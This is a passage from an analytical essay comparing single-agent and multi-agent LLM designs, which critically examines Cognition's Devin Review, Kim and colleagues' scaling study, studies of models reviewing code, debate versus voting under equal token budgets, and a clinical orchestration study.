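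Devin writes a pull request (a set of code changes proposed for approval), and a second agent, Devin Review, inspects it with a clean context. Yan reports that the reviewer catches an average of two bugs per pull request, and that about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors or security holes. The two agents then go back and forth, so most bugs are fixed before a person looks at the code.

Cognition found that this works best when the reviewer knows nothing of the coder's earlier work, even though the company's first principle was to share context. Yan gives two reasons. A reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions has to work out what the code does by reading it, so it may question things the coder took for granted, including an insecure design that the user asked for. Models also tend to reason worse as their context grows, and a coder that has worked for hours has a very long one.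 The coder, which knows more about what the user wants, then decides which of the reviewer's findings to act on. Without this step, the two agents can loop endlessly or make changes that nobody wanted. This setup still follows the second principle, because one agent makes all the decisions about the code.

**A "smart friend".** In October 2025 Cognition released SWE-1.5, a fast and cheap coding model, and let it consult a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, when a task became difficult. This saved money and time, but Yan admits that SWE-1.5 was too weak for the arrangement to work well. The weaker model had to decide when to get help and what to ask, and it did both badly. Passing on its full context helped, as did having it ask broad questions such as what to do next. The stronger model also needed guidance, because it tended to guess at the contents of important files the weaker model hadn't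 opened instead of telling it to read them. Yan says that SWE-1.6, the successor, narrows the gap but still falls short of what Cognition wants. He also says that pairing Claude and GPT models has brought real gains on the hardest problems, but he gives no figures.

For larger jobs, a manager Devin divides the work, starts child Devins and combines their results. Yan lists several faults that Cognition is still working on. Managers give overly detailed instructions despite having little context on the code, and they assume their children have the same information they do. Children don't, by default, pass on discoveries that other children need. This arrangement is the closest to the one Yan rejected in 2025, and it is hard to reconcile with a strict single-writer rule because several children may be changing code at once. Yan says the manager keeps the children's decisions consistent, but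 each of the faults he lists could prevent this.

Cognition's evidence is weaker than Anthropic's, which at least includes a comparison with a single agent. Cognition reports its two-bugs figure without a false-alarm rate, an estimate of the bugs missed, or a comparison with a reviewer that shares the coder's context. Both companies profit if customers trust agents with larger jobs, so they had less reason to exaggerate their failures than their successes. Their admissions of failure may therefore be more informative than their success figures.

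### Can a model usefully review its own work?

Yan expects readers to doubt that a model can find many problems in its own code. He replies that an agent has no ego to protect, and that any bias the coder and reviewer share must come from training, which he assumes is good enough. But models share many errors, even when different companies made them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Pairs from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked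 shared mistakes as correct.

Other kinds of questions give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the estimation errors of small models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than those of unrelated models. These results partly help Yan's case, because if models from different companies make much the same mistakes, a reviewer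 that runs on the coder's own model may not be much worse than one that runs on another.

But these studies measured whether models give the same wrong answers, and a model may still recognise a mistake it would have made itself. *Broken by Default* (2026) returned 89 pieces of provably vulnerable code to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models flagged 70, or 79%. But every piece was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

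Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, also measured the harm done by review. They gave 116 programming problems to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, then had each model review both sets of drafts in a clean context. The reviewer could not run the code and returned either the original program or a corrected one.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
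|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, it fixed 21 and broke 6. Claude fixed 3 of its own and broke 3, so its self-review cost money without a net gain. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. This fits the break-even rule for verifiers, which is harder to meet when the writer is accurate. GPT-5.5's gain from self-review is still substantial, though some of it may come from having a second try at the problem, which the experiment did not test separately. Claude writing alone scored slightly higher than Claude reviewing GPT-5.5's programs and cost about half as much, so anyone with access to both models would have done better to let Claude write alone.

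The benefit of a clean context is less certain than Cognition suggests. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% and reviews in the session that had produced the work scored 27.1%, but the difference was not significant. A second review in the original session was clearly worse, at 21.7%. In the first version of the paper, Song had claimed a clear advantage for fresh sessions over a single self-review, but it disappeared when he excluded a run whose records he could not verify and averaged the rest.

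Using a different model for one of the reviews may help. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song found that one fresh review by the writing model plus one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the writing model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Both papers are single-author preprints, and Song counted matches with an automatic program without checking them by hand.

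*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on a model as reviewer. Ten recent models each judged 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, without being told who had written them. On average the models were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. On these results, a reviewer that accepts 77% of wrong code accepts at most about 92% of correct code. If 75% of the coder's changes are correct, using this reviewer raises the share of correct work among accepted changes only to 78%.

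Cognition's figure of two bugs per pull request is compatible with this. A reviewer can find two real bugs and miss a third, and finding a particular fault is easier than confirming that a whole change is correct. An agent had already submitted the experiment's wrong implementations as finished, so it had probably fixed the easier mistakes, but the same is true of Devin's pull requests. A person who takes a clean review as proof that the code works would often be mistaken.

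An external check was more useful. Cuadron and Gupta had agents work through chains of 20 coding requests, each built on the code left by the previous ones, and the agents completed 51% of the chains. When the harness returned "verification failed" after each failed request and allowed one repair, they completed 59%, although the repairs also broke more tests that had previously passed. In tests with two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of rejection without details. Wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the completion rate by at most two points, because the agents nearly always kept the code working.

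Cuadron and Gupta recommend that multi-agent systems send the verdict directly to the subagent that did the work. Cognition's reviewer already reports to the agent that writes the code. A manager with child agents would have to relay the verdict, and Yan lists communication between agents among the problems Cognition is still trying to fix.

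## A controlled comparison of five ways to coordinate agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to run an experiment that changed only how the agents worked together, which neither Cognition nor Anthropic had done. The team, from Google and MIT, gave the same tasks, tools and task instructions to a single agent and to four kinds of multi-agent system. The April 2026 version of the paper covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one design and one benchmark, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An orchestrator raised the average score on financial research by 80.8% and halved it on a crafting game, so both companies can find support in the results.

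### Who can message whom

Each multi-agent design has three agents that do the work. The designs differ in which messages the harness allows.

| Design | Who can message whom | Turns per task | Overhead | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody, since one loop does everything | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent | Nobody; a last step merges the agents' answers | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
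| Decentralized | Every agent can message every other, in three rounds of debate | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralized | The orchestrator and each subagent can message each other, but subagents cannot message one another | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | As in the centralized design, plus some messages between subagents | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

A turn is one exchange in which a model reasons and responds. Overhead is the number of extra turns as a percentage of the turns a single agent takes. Anthropic's Research system and Cognition's manager with its child Devins are centralized designs. The independent design is closer to Yan's Flappy Bird example.

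The averages in the table cover the four benchmarks in the paper's first version. On these, three of the multi-agent designs scored within 1.5 points of the single agent and took about four to six times as many turns. Independent agents scored almost ten points lower.

Turns also rise faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents. It predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with a smaller team in the decentralized design.

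### Financial research and crafting

The results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table gives the single agent's score on each benchmark and the relative change under three of the other designs. For example, +80.8% means the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for an entry-level analyst) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
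| Workbench (office tasks such as email and scheduling) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.7% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (facts spread over many websites) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.4% | −41.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | −6% |

The hybrid design gained 73.2% on finance and lost 39.0% on PlanCraft, the smallest loss there. The last two rows are averages over the nine models with scores listed in the paper, although the number given in its text is eight. Each model attempted only 20 tasks on each of these two benchmarks, so a single score is uncertain by about 20 points either way and differences of a few points mean little.

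The multi-agent systems did worse on PlanCraft because its tasks have to be done in sequence. Each crafting action changes the inventory that the next one starts from, so agents can't usefully act at the same time. If an item takes three steps (looking up the recipe, placing the materials in the crafting grid and crafting), a single agent takes them in order and has every earlier result in its context. The multi-agent systems divided such tasks anyway. If one subagent looks up the recipe and another checks the inventory, the subagent that crafts has to get both results from the orchestrator, although it could have found them itself in a step or two. These messages use up turns and add no information about the earlier work, and they can lose some of it.

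In the finance traces, by contrast, no subagent needed another's answer before it could begin. One researched regulation and news, another searched the company's filings with the US securities regulator, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator could then compare all three reports before answering. Even independent agents, which had no such orchestrator, scored 57% higher than the single agent, so most of the gain on finance seems to come from covering several lines of research rather than from checking the results.

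Predicting which tasks will divide well is harder. Kim and colleagues score each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and suggest that multi-agent systems stop being worthwhile above about 0.40. But Finance Agent, which had the largest gain, scores 0.407, and PlanCraft, which had the largest loss, scores 0.419, so the score doesn't separate them. The score is also partly circular, because one of its three components is how much multi-agent systems lost on the benchmark. Kim and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on whether a task breaks into separable parts, but they have no independent measure of this. They describe SWE-bench Verified as decomposable, yet none of the four multi-agent designs beat the single agent's average on it.

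The orchestrator reduced some kinds of error. Context omission, in which an agent fails to use something already established, occurred at a rate of 8.3% in the centralized design, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline. The hybrid design adds messages between subagents to the centralized design, and these brought new errors. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in the centralized design and 12.4% in the hybrid one. This is a small-scale example of the critics' argument that added complexity makes agent systems less reliable.

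### Did every design get the same computation?

Kim and colleagues say the designs were matched in computation, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. Their other figures are difficult to reconcile with this. The centralized design and the single agent succeeded almost equally often, so if they had used the same number of tokens, their successes per thousand tokens would also have been almost equal. The paper reports 21.5 for the centralized design and 67.7 for the single agent.

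The limits on steps don't match either. According to the appendix, the single agent could run its loop at most ten times. Under an orchestrator, each of three subagents could run its loop three times per round for up to five rounds, for a total of 45 runs. The main text, however, says the single agent received proportionally more rounds to compensate for working alone.

If the multi-agent systems did get more computation, that may explain some of the gain on finance, as with Anthropic's figure of 90.2%. The same flaw would make the loss on PlanCraft more convincing, because it happened despite the extra computation.

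The experiment also measures average success rather than consistency. The first version of the paper reports 14,742 runs, slightly fewer than one per combination of task, model and design. Without repeated runs, these results can't show whether an orchestrator makes an agent more consistent.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's score from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measures such as overhead. Write P for the single agent's score and n for the number of agents. In the first version, the part of the equation that depends directly on adding agents is

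0.063 × log(1 + n) − 0.408 × P × log(1 + n)

where P is in standardized units. The two terms cancel when P is 0.063/0.408, or about 0.154, which the paper converts to a score of roughly 45%. Below this, extra agents raise the predicted score, and above it they lower it.

The idea is plausible for the same reason that an added verifier helps a weak agent more than a strong one. But 45% is a rough figure at best. The calculation uses only two terms of the equation, while overhead and the other coordination measures also change when a developer adds agents.

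The April version tests the threshold on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and reports that 94% of cases fit. The individual scores show how much this depends on choosing the design afterwards. Across the 18 listed pairs of model and benchmark, the single agent scored above 45% in eight. In seven of those, not even the best of the four multi-agent designs beat it. The single agent scored below 45% in nine pairs, and in all nine at least one multi-agent design did better. (In the remaining pair it scored exactly 45%, and every multi-agent design did worse.)

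Taking the best of four uncertain scores favours the multi-agent side, so the nine gains are weaker evidence than the seven failures. Developers have to pick a design in advance. If they had always picked an orchestrator, the average score would have fallen from 66% to 55% in the eight strong cases and risen from 23% to 28% in the nine weak ones. These differences are probably exaggerated, because a single-agent score that was high or low partly by luck would tend to move back towards the average on a second run, even without an orchestrator.

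The researchers describe falling returns as their "most robustly supported result", but their significance tests support a weaker claim. Because results from the same benchmark tend to be similar, they ran a stricter test that allows for this. The single agent's score passed with p = 0.004 (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect), but that may only mean that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for several. Falling returns would appear in the term that combines the single agent's score with the number of agents, which did not pass (p = 0.105). A related term, which combines the single agent's score with error amplification, passed (p = 0.030) but was not significant under a separate correction for testing 19 terms at once.

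A single agent scored above 45% on PlanCraft, which is strictly sequential, and below 45% on Finance Agent, which is easy to divide, so either the threshold or the shape of the task could explain the two largest effects. The results on the other two benchmarks fit the threshold less well. A single agent scored only 31.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, yet adding an orchestrator helped practically not at all, and it scored 62.9% on Workbench, yet the decentralized design still gained slightly.

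### Do more tools make coordination worse?

The paper also argues that coordination does the most harm on tasks with many tools. According to the paper, several agents have to share a fixed budget of tokens, which leaves each of them too few to work through a long list of tools. The strongest evidence in the first version is a coefficient of −0.330 on the number of tools multiplied by efficiency, where efficiency is the success rate divided by the relative number of turns.

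That coefficient seems to contradict the paper's description. In the paper's example with 16 tools, it lowers the predicted score by 2.46 for the single agent, the most efficient design, and by 0.39 for the hybrid, the least efficient. Read literally, this means efficiency matters less when there are many tools. A separate term for overhead and tools does match the paper's description, so the fitted equation gives mixed evidence.

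The scores show no clear trend with the number of tools. Workbench has 16 tools, and the multi-agent designs' results ranged from −11% to about +6%. PlanCraft has four tools and the heaviest losses. Terminal-Bench has two, and the centralized design still lost 19%. In the April version, the efficiency term fails the stricter test (p = 0.205), and the paper now presents the trade-off as an unconfirmed pattern.

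Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives a different kind of overhead, which arises when a developer divides the tools among agents. With 16 tools and three agents, each agent has about five. An agent that needs a tool it lacks has to find out which agent has it, hand over that part of the problem and interpret the result without having seen how it was produced. A shared directory of tools removes much of the searching. This is a reasonable warning for teams of specialists, but Kim and colleagues gave all designs the same access to tools, so this overhead probably doesn't explain their results.

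### What the figure of 17.2 measures

The paper's most quoted numbers are its error amplification values: 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized. In Google's summary of the research, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) describe error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and say the orchestrator catches mistakes before they spread. A reader could easily conclude that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, especially since the first version of the paper defines error amplification as the multi-agent system's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

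On these benchmarks, that ratio could never come close to 17. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so a system that failed every single task would have a ratio of only 1/0.534, or 1.87. For a ratio of 17.2, the single agent would have to fail on fewer than 6% of tasks. Dividing the published failure rates gives the following:

| Design and tasks | Failure rate | Single agent's failure rate | Ratio |
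|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, PlanCraft | 83.0% | 43.2% | 1.92 |
| Centralized, PlanCraft | 71.8% | 43.2% | 1.66 |
| Centralized, Finance Agent | 36.9% | 65.1% | 0.57 |
| Independent, first four benchmarks | 63.0% | 53.4% | 1.18 |
| Centralized, first four benchmarks | 53.7% | 53.4% | 1.01 |

An orchestrator therefore made failure about 1.7 times as likely on PlanCraft but slightly more than half as likely on finance. Overall, it made almost no difference across the four benchmarks.

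The April version distinguishes the two measures. It reports that the ratio of task failure rates averages only about 1.1 to 1.3. It keeps 17.2 and 4.4 as trace-level values, which reflect extra work caused by coordination failures. The researchers estimated these values from the tokens in records of the agents' runs. Such values can be far higher than the ratio of task failure rates because agents can repeat or repair a lot of work without failing the task.

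Even with this explanation, 17.2 is hard to interpret. The paper's classification of errors gives independent agents a coordination failure rate of zero, because they never coordinate. In its count of factual errors, independent agents made only 4.6% more than a single agent, while the designs in which agents check one another made 22.7% fewer on average. This is better evidence that checking helps, but the effect is much smaller than one would expect from the quoted numbers. Each design also has only one trace-level value for all six benchmarks, so a developer can't use 4.4 to predict what an orchestrator will do on a particular task. According to the first version of the paper, error amplification does more harm when there are many tools, but in the April version this effect is no longer significant and has the opposite sign.

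Later papers have repeated the numbers without these qualifications. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) reports that uncoordinated agents amplify errors by up to 17 times and centralized ones by about 4.4 times. It credits both figures to a different paper, Cemri and colleagues' classification of multi-agent failures. Banu describes the figures as a ratio of failure rates, as the first version did, and compares them with a formula.

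In Banu's formula, n agents each do one part of a task, each part goes wrong with probability p, and the task fails if any part does. The task then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most n × p. If a reviewer catches a share d of the errors, this limit falls to n × p × (1 − d). With three agents that each err 10% of the time, the task fails 27.1% of the time without a reviewer and 14.3% of the time with one that catches half the errors.

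Kim and colleagues used three agents, so the formula would allow a ratio of at most 3. Banu recognises that the figures don't fit and warns against reading them as estimates of n or d, but still counts them as support for the claim that a reviewer limits the spread of errors. The formula also makes dividing the work look worse than it is, because the limit of 3 comes from comparing a whole task with a third of one. A single agent that did all three parts, with the same 10% error rate on each, would also fail 27.1% of the time.

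*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models failure more directly, using three agents that answer the same question and a voter that combines their answers. The paper counts the system as failing if the voter fails or, as a cautious assumption, if at least two agents are wrong. A shared cause can make all three wrong at once. Adding agents can't make the system fail less often than the voter does. An orchestrator that combines its subagents' results limits reliability in a similar way, as the crashes of Magentic-One's orchestrator illustrate. Rabanser and colleagues, writing after the first version of Kim's paper, still list as an open question when agents amplify one another's errors and when they dampen them.

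### Predicting the best design

The fitted equation is meant to help developers choose a design without testing every option. Its cross-validated R², the share of the variation in scores that it predicts on data left out of the fitting, is 0.373 across six benchmarks. It was 0.513 in the first version of the paper, which analysed four. The six-benchmark figure rises to 0.413 when the equation uses a model's average score as a single agent instead of the general measure of its ability.

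Kim and colleagues also report that the equation picks the best design for 87% of configurations left out of the fitting, but those configurations come from benchmarks used in the fitting. When they left out a whole benchmark, the equation had trouble predicting the actual scores. A developer with a new kind of task would also be applying the equation to a task it wasn't fitted on.

The equation also wrongly predicted that the hybrid design would be best on BrowseComp-Plus for three new models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It was best for none of them. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid scored 39%, below the single agent's 45%, while the centralized and decentralized designs both reached 48%. The Gemini models gained more over a single agent. Pro went from 36% to 50% with the decentralized design, and Flash went from 34% to 48% with the centralized one. Independent agents also scored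 slightly higher than a single agent with both Gemini models, so that design does not always do worse.

Seven centralized teams that mixed strong and weak models scored on average 12.6 points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Within each company's models, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents did slightly better than the reverse. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet directing Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42%, compared with 37% with the roles reversed. The differences are small for 100 questions, but they suggest that a developer who can make only a few calls to a strong model should not automatically use them for the orchestrator.

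Most of the models in the study date from 2025. If adding agents helps less as the single agent improves, newer models should benefit less from it on these same benchmarks. But people also give newer models longer and harder tasks, and a single agent may again score well below 45% on them.

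## One agent or several with the same amount of reasoning

When a team of agents outscores a single agent, the extra computation may explain the whole gain. Anthropic's own figures supported this explanation. Kim and colleagues tried to give every design the same computation, but it is unclear whether they succeeded.

Discussion is expensive because agents have to read one another's answers. Five agents that debate a question for three rounds make 15 model calls, and in the last two rounds each call also takes in four other answers. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) works out how many separate attempts at the question would use the same number of tokens. With K agents, T rounds, and r for the share of one attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads, the number is

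KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

If the model writes about as much as it reads, r is one half and the debate uses as much compute as 35 attempts. A fair comparison is therefore a majority vote over 35 independent attempts.

A majority vote among only five agents can beat a debate among them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses results from Choi and colleagues, averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark. One attempt by a single agent scored 67.0%. A majority vote on five agents' first answers, before any agent had read another's, scored 74.7%. The debate that followed used more tokens and lowered accuracy to 71.5%, which was still 4.5 points above the single attempt.

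Debate can also make wrong answers look more certain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, debate hard multiple-choice questions. After the debate, all five agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently. Anyone who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would have accepted many more wrong answers after the debate.

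### Equal limits on thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five kinds of team under the same limit on thinking tokens. These are the tokens a model writes while reasoning, excluding its prompt and final answer. They tested multi-hop questions, which require a chain of several facts, from FRAMES and from the part of MuSiQue whose questions need four steps. The models, which had no tools, were Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

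The single agent got the whole budget in one call. The teams had to split it:

- **Sequential:** a planner breaks the question into steps, a worker does each step and passes on its result, and a last agent gives the answer.
- **Subtasks:** a planner sets independent subtasks and workers do them in parallel.
- **Roles:** four workers get the whole question, two as solvers, one to extract facts and one as a sceptic.
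- **Debate:** two agents answer, criticise each other's answers and revise them, and a judge picks one.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently and a judge picks one.

The table gives average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Thinking budget | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
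| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent has the highest average at 500 tokens and above, but at 10,000 tokens it leads the best team by only 0.3 points.

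These budgets are upper limits, and the models often used far less. With a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens on MuSiQue, the DeepSeek model used 724 on average as a single agent and scored 41.7%. In a debate it used 2,506, more than three times as many, and scored 36.0%. The near-ties at the bottom of the table also make the teams look more efficient than they were. With Qwen on FRAMES, the ensemble matched the single agent's score of 26.3% but used 5,571 tokens, compared with 1,307 for the single agent.

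With a budget of 100 tokens, most of the teams outperformed the single agent. The biggest gap was with Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, where the sequential pipeline scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%. But that comparison wasn't equal, because a thinking budget is only a guide for Gemini, and its own count was 281 tokens for the pipeline and 84 for the single agent. At 500 tokens the pipeline still led on FRAMES, by 66.0% to 60.0%. This time Gemini's count was lower for the pipeline than for the single agent, although the pipeline's visible reasoning was longer. Tran and Kiela found that the two ways of counting differed so much that they could match only the budgets they had requested. From 1,000 tokens on, the single agent was slightly ahead.

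Debate is the more stubborn exception. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, it beat the plain single agent at all six budgets. At 5,000 tokens it scored 47.0% to the single agent's 41.9%, with about three times as many thinking tokens by Gemini's count. Tran and Kiela also tried a single agent whose prompt told it to weigh several readings of the question first, and this version reached 45.5%, which closes most of the gap. At 10,000 tokens it scored 43.6% against debate's 45.8%, and the paper's confidence intervals for the two don't overlap. This conflicts with the paper's summary, according to which a single agent is the best system or statistically tied with it at every budget except the smallest. (The printed interval for debate doesn't contain debate's own score, so these intervals deserve some caution.)

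So a single agent looks like the better default for questions of this kind, but Tran and Kiela have not shown that it always does better. They also did not measure whether either design gives the same answer when given the same question twice.

### What a message can carry

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win, based on the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents write from that context and pass on. Then

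I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; X) is the mutual information between Y and X, meaning how much learning X reduces one's uncertainty about Y. It follows that the lowest achievable error rate with C is no higher than with M. The proof is simple: anyone who has C can write M from it and then do whatever the recipient of M would have done. In the invoice example, a subagent that receives only "wrong date format" cannot recover the customer's actual complaint.

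The inequality is true, but it applies to the best possible predictor, and no actual model is one. Suppose a question depends on the sum of 500 numbers. The sum contains no information that the list lacks, but a model that receives the sum from another agent will probably do better than one that receives the list. By the same inequality, the single agent's own thinking adds no information about the answer, because the model produces it from the question and what it already knows. Yet that thinking raised the single agent's average from 29% to about 42%. Computation can improve answers without adding information, and the inequality doesn't show whether one agent or several will compute better with a given number of tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes the same objection.

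The argument also assumes that the agents work only from each other's messages. In Tran and Kiela's sequential pipeline, every worker and the final agent also receive the original question, so a bad message does less damage than the formula might suggest. Their error analysis is consistent with this. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the pipeline on 72. In only 23 of the 124 (19%), the pipeline reached the correct answer in its reasoning but lost it before the end. In the other 101, the answer never came up. The pipeline had considered nearly twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, and Tran and Kiela think it drifted away from the conditions in the question. Incomplete messages could have caused some of that drift.

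More importantly, M has to come from C alone. Once a subagent opens a web page that the orchestrator hasn't seen, its message can contain something new, and the inequality no longer favours the orchestrator's context. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states the condition precisely. If X₁ to X_K are the pieces of evidence that only one agent has, messages can add information only when

I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) > 0

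that is, when the private evidence taken together reveals something about the answer beyond what all the agents already share. Tran and Kiela's teams never met this condition because every agent ran on the same model and had the same question. Anthropic's research subagents do meet it. But a single agent could open those pages too, so the team has an advantage only if the pages don't fit into one context, if one agent reads them less well, or if there is no time to read them one after another.

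Giving agents separate evidence is also not enough, because they have to share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a task in which five agents choose among four candidates. All of them see criteria that favour the wrong candidate, and each also sees two of the six criteria that favour the right one. A single Llama 3.1 8B agent with all the evidence got 92.5% right, using 777 tokens. Five agents with divided evidence debated for 23,604 tokens and got 18.2% right, below the 25% they would have got by guessing. All five agents mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases. They mostly agreed on the wrong candidate in the first round and did not change their choice.

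The debate beat a vote among agents that saw the same divided evidence but never communicated. The vote scored 1% with nearly the same compute. Communication therefore helped, but far less than putting all the evidence in one place. The test used a small model on an artificial task, and agents running a stronger model would presumably share more of their evidence.

### When one context gets too long

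The inequality assumes that the single agent makes full use of C, but real models don't. As the input grows, a model has to spread its attention over more text, and irrelevant passages can mislead it. Tran and Kiela cite Liu and colleagues, who found that models overlook facts in the middle of a long input, and Du and colleagues, who found that length alone hurts performance even when the model retrieves the right facts. If the single agent effectively has only a damaged version of C, a team could do better by passing messages that keep the important parts.

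Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging Qwen's reasoning text before it answered, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. On undamaged MuSiQue runs, the single agent scored 26.0% and the sequential pipeline 22.9%. When they replaced 30% of the reasoning with random tokens, the single agent still led, 24.3% to 21.7%. At 70%, the pipeline led, 22.5% to 20.0%. Masking 70% of the words gave the pipeline a lead of about one point. Deleting words did not produce a lasting reversal, and inserting irrelevant sentences produced none.

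This supports the theory modestly. The reversal is small and appears only when the damage is severe, and random words in a model's reasoning are not much like a long record of real work. The pipeline may also have an advantage specific to this test, because each worker writes a fresh output after the damage and the next worker starts from that output.

*Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mount Sinai in New York, tested the more practical case of one agent with too much to do. Agents received batches of 5 to 80 unrelated tasks of three types: finding research abstracts on cancer, extracting fields from hospital discharge notes, and calculating doses. The single agent received the whole batch and could use every tool. In the other design, an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker with one tool,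 then merged the replies.

| | Orchestrated, 5 tasks | Orchestrated, 80 tasks | Single agent, 5 tasks | Single agent, 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four models | 90.6% | 65.3% | 73.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 91.4% | 96% | 33.9% |

The other models were GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B. None was a leading model by 2026, and Llama-2-70B, released in 2023, originally had a context window of only about 4,000 tokens. Many of the large single-agent batches with Llama and Qwen failed to return an answer in the required format. If those batches counted as wrong, part of the drop in the pooled figures comes from failed runs rather than poor answers. GPT-4.1-mini gives a cleaner comparison, and the single agent using it still lost nearly two thirds of its accuracy.

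The single agent also used far more computation. At 80 tasks, GPT-4.1-mini used 3.9 million tokens as a single agent and 60,000 with an orchestrator. An agent that works through a batch in one conversation rereads the growing record at every turn, which used far more tokens than coordination did. The orchestrated system took about three times as long as the single agent at five tasks, but only a little over a third as long at 80.

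The orchestrator may not have been necessary. Each worker was already a fresh model instance with one task and one tool, so an ordinary program could have started the same workers in a loop and collected their answers. Klang and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest it would have done at least as well. A worker sees one task whether the batch contains 5 or 80, so its accuracy should not depend on the size of the batch. Yet the orchestrated system lost 25 points between the smallest and largest batches. The loss most likely came from the orchestrator, which handled the whole batch, choosing the tools and merging the answers. A loop would probably have avoided much of this loss, provided the program could tell the three kinds of task apart.

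The study is therefore strong evidence for short, separate contexts but weak evidence for orchestration. Its tasks were unrelated, so the loss of shared context that Yan warned about could not arise.

### Stronger models and smaller gains

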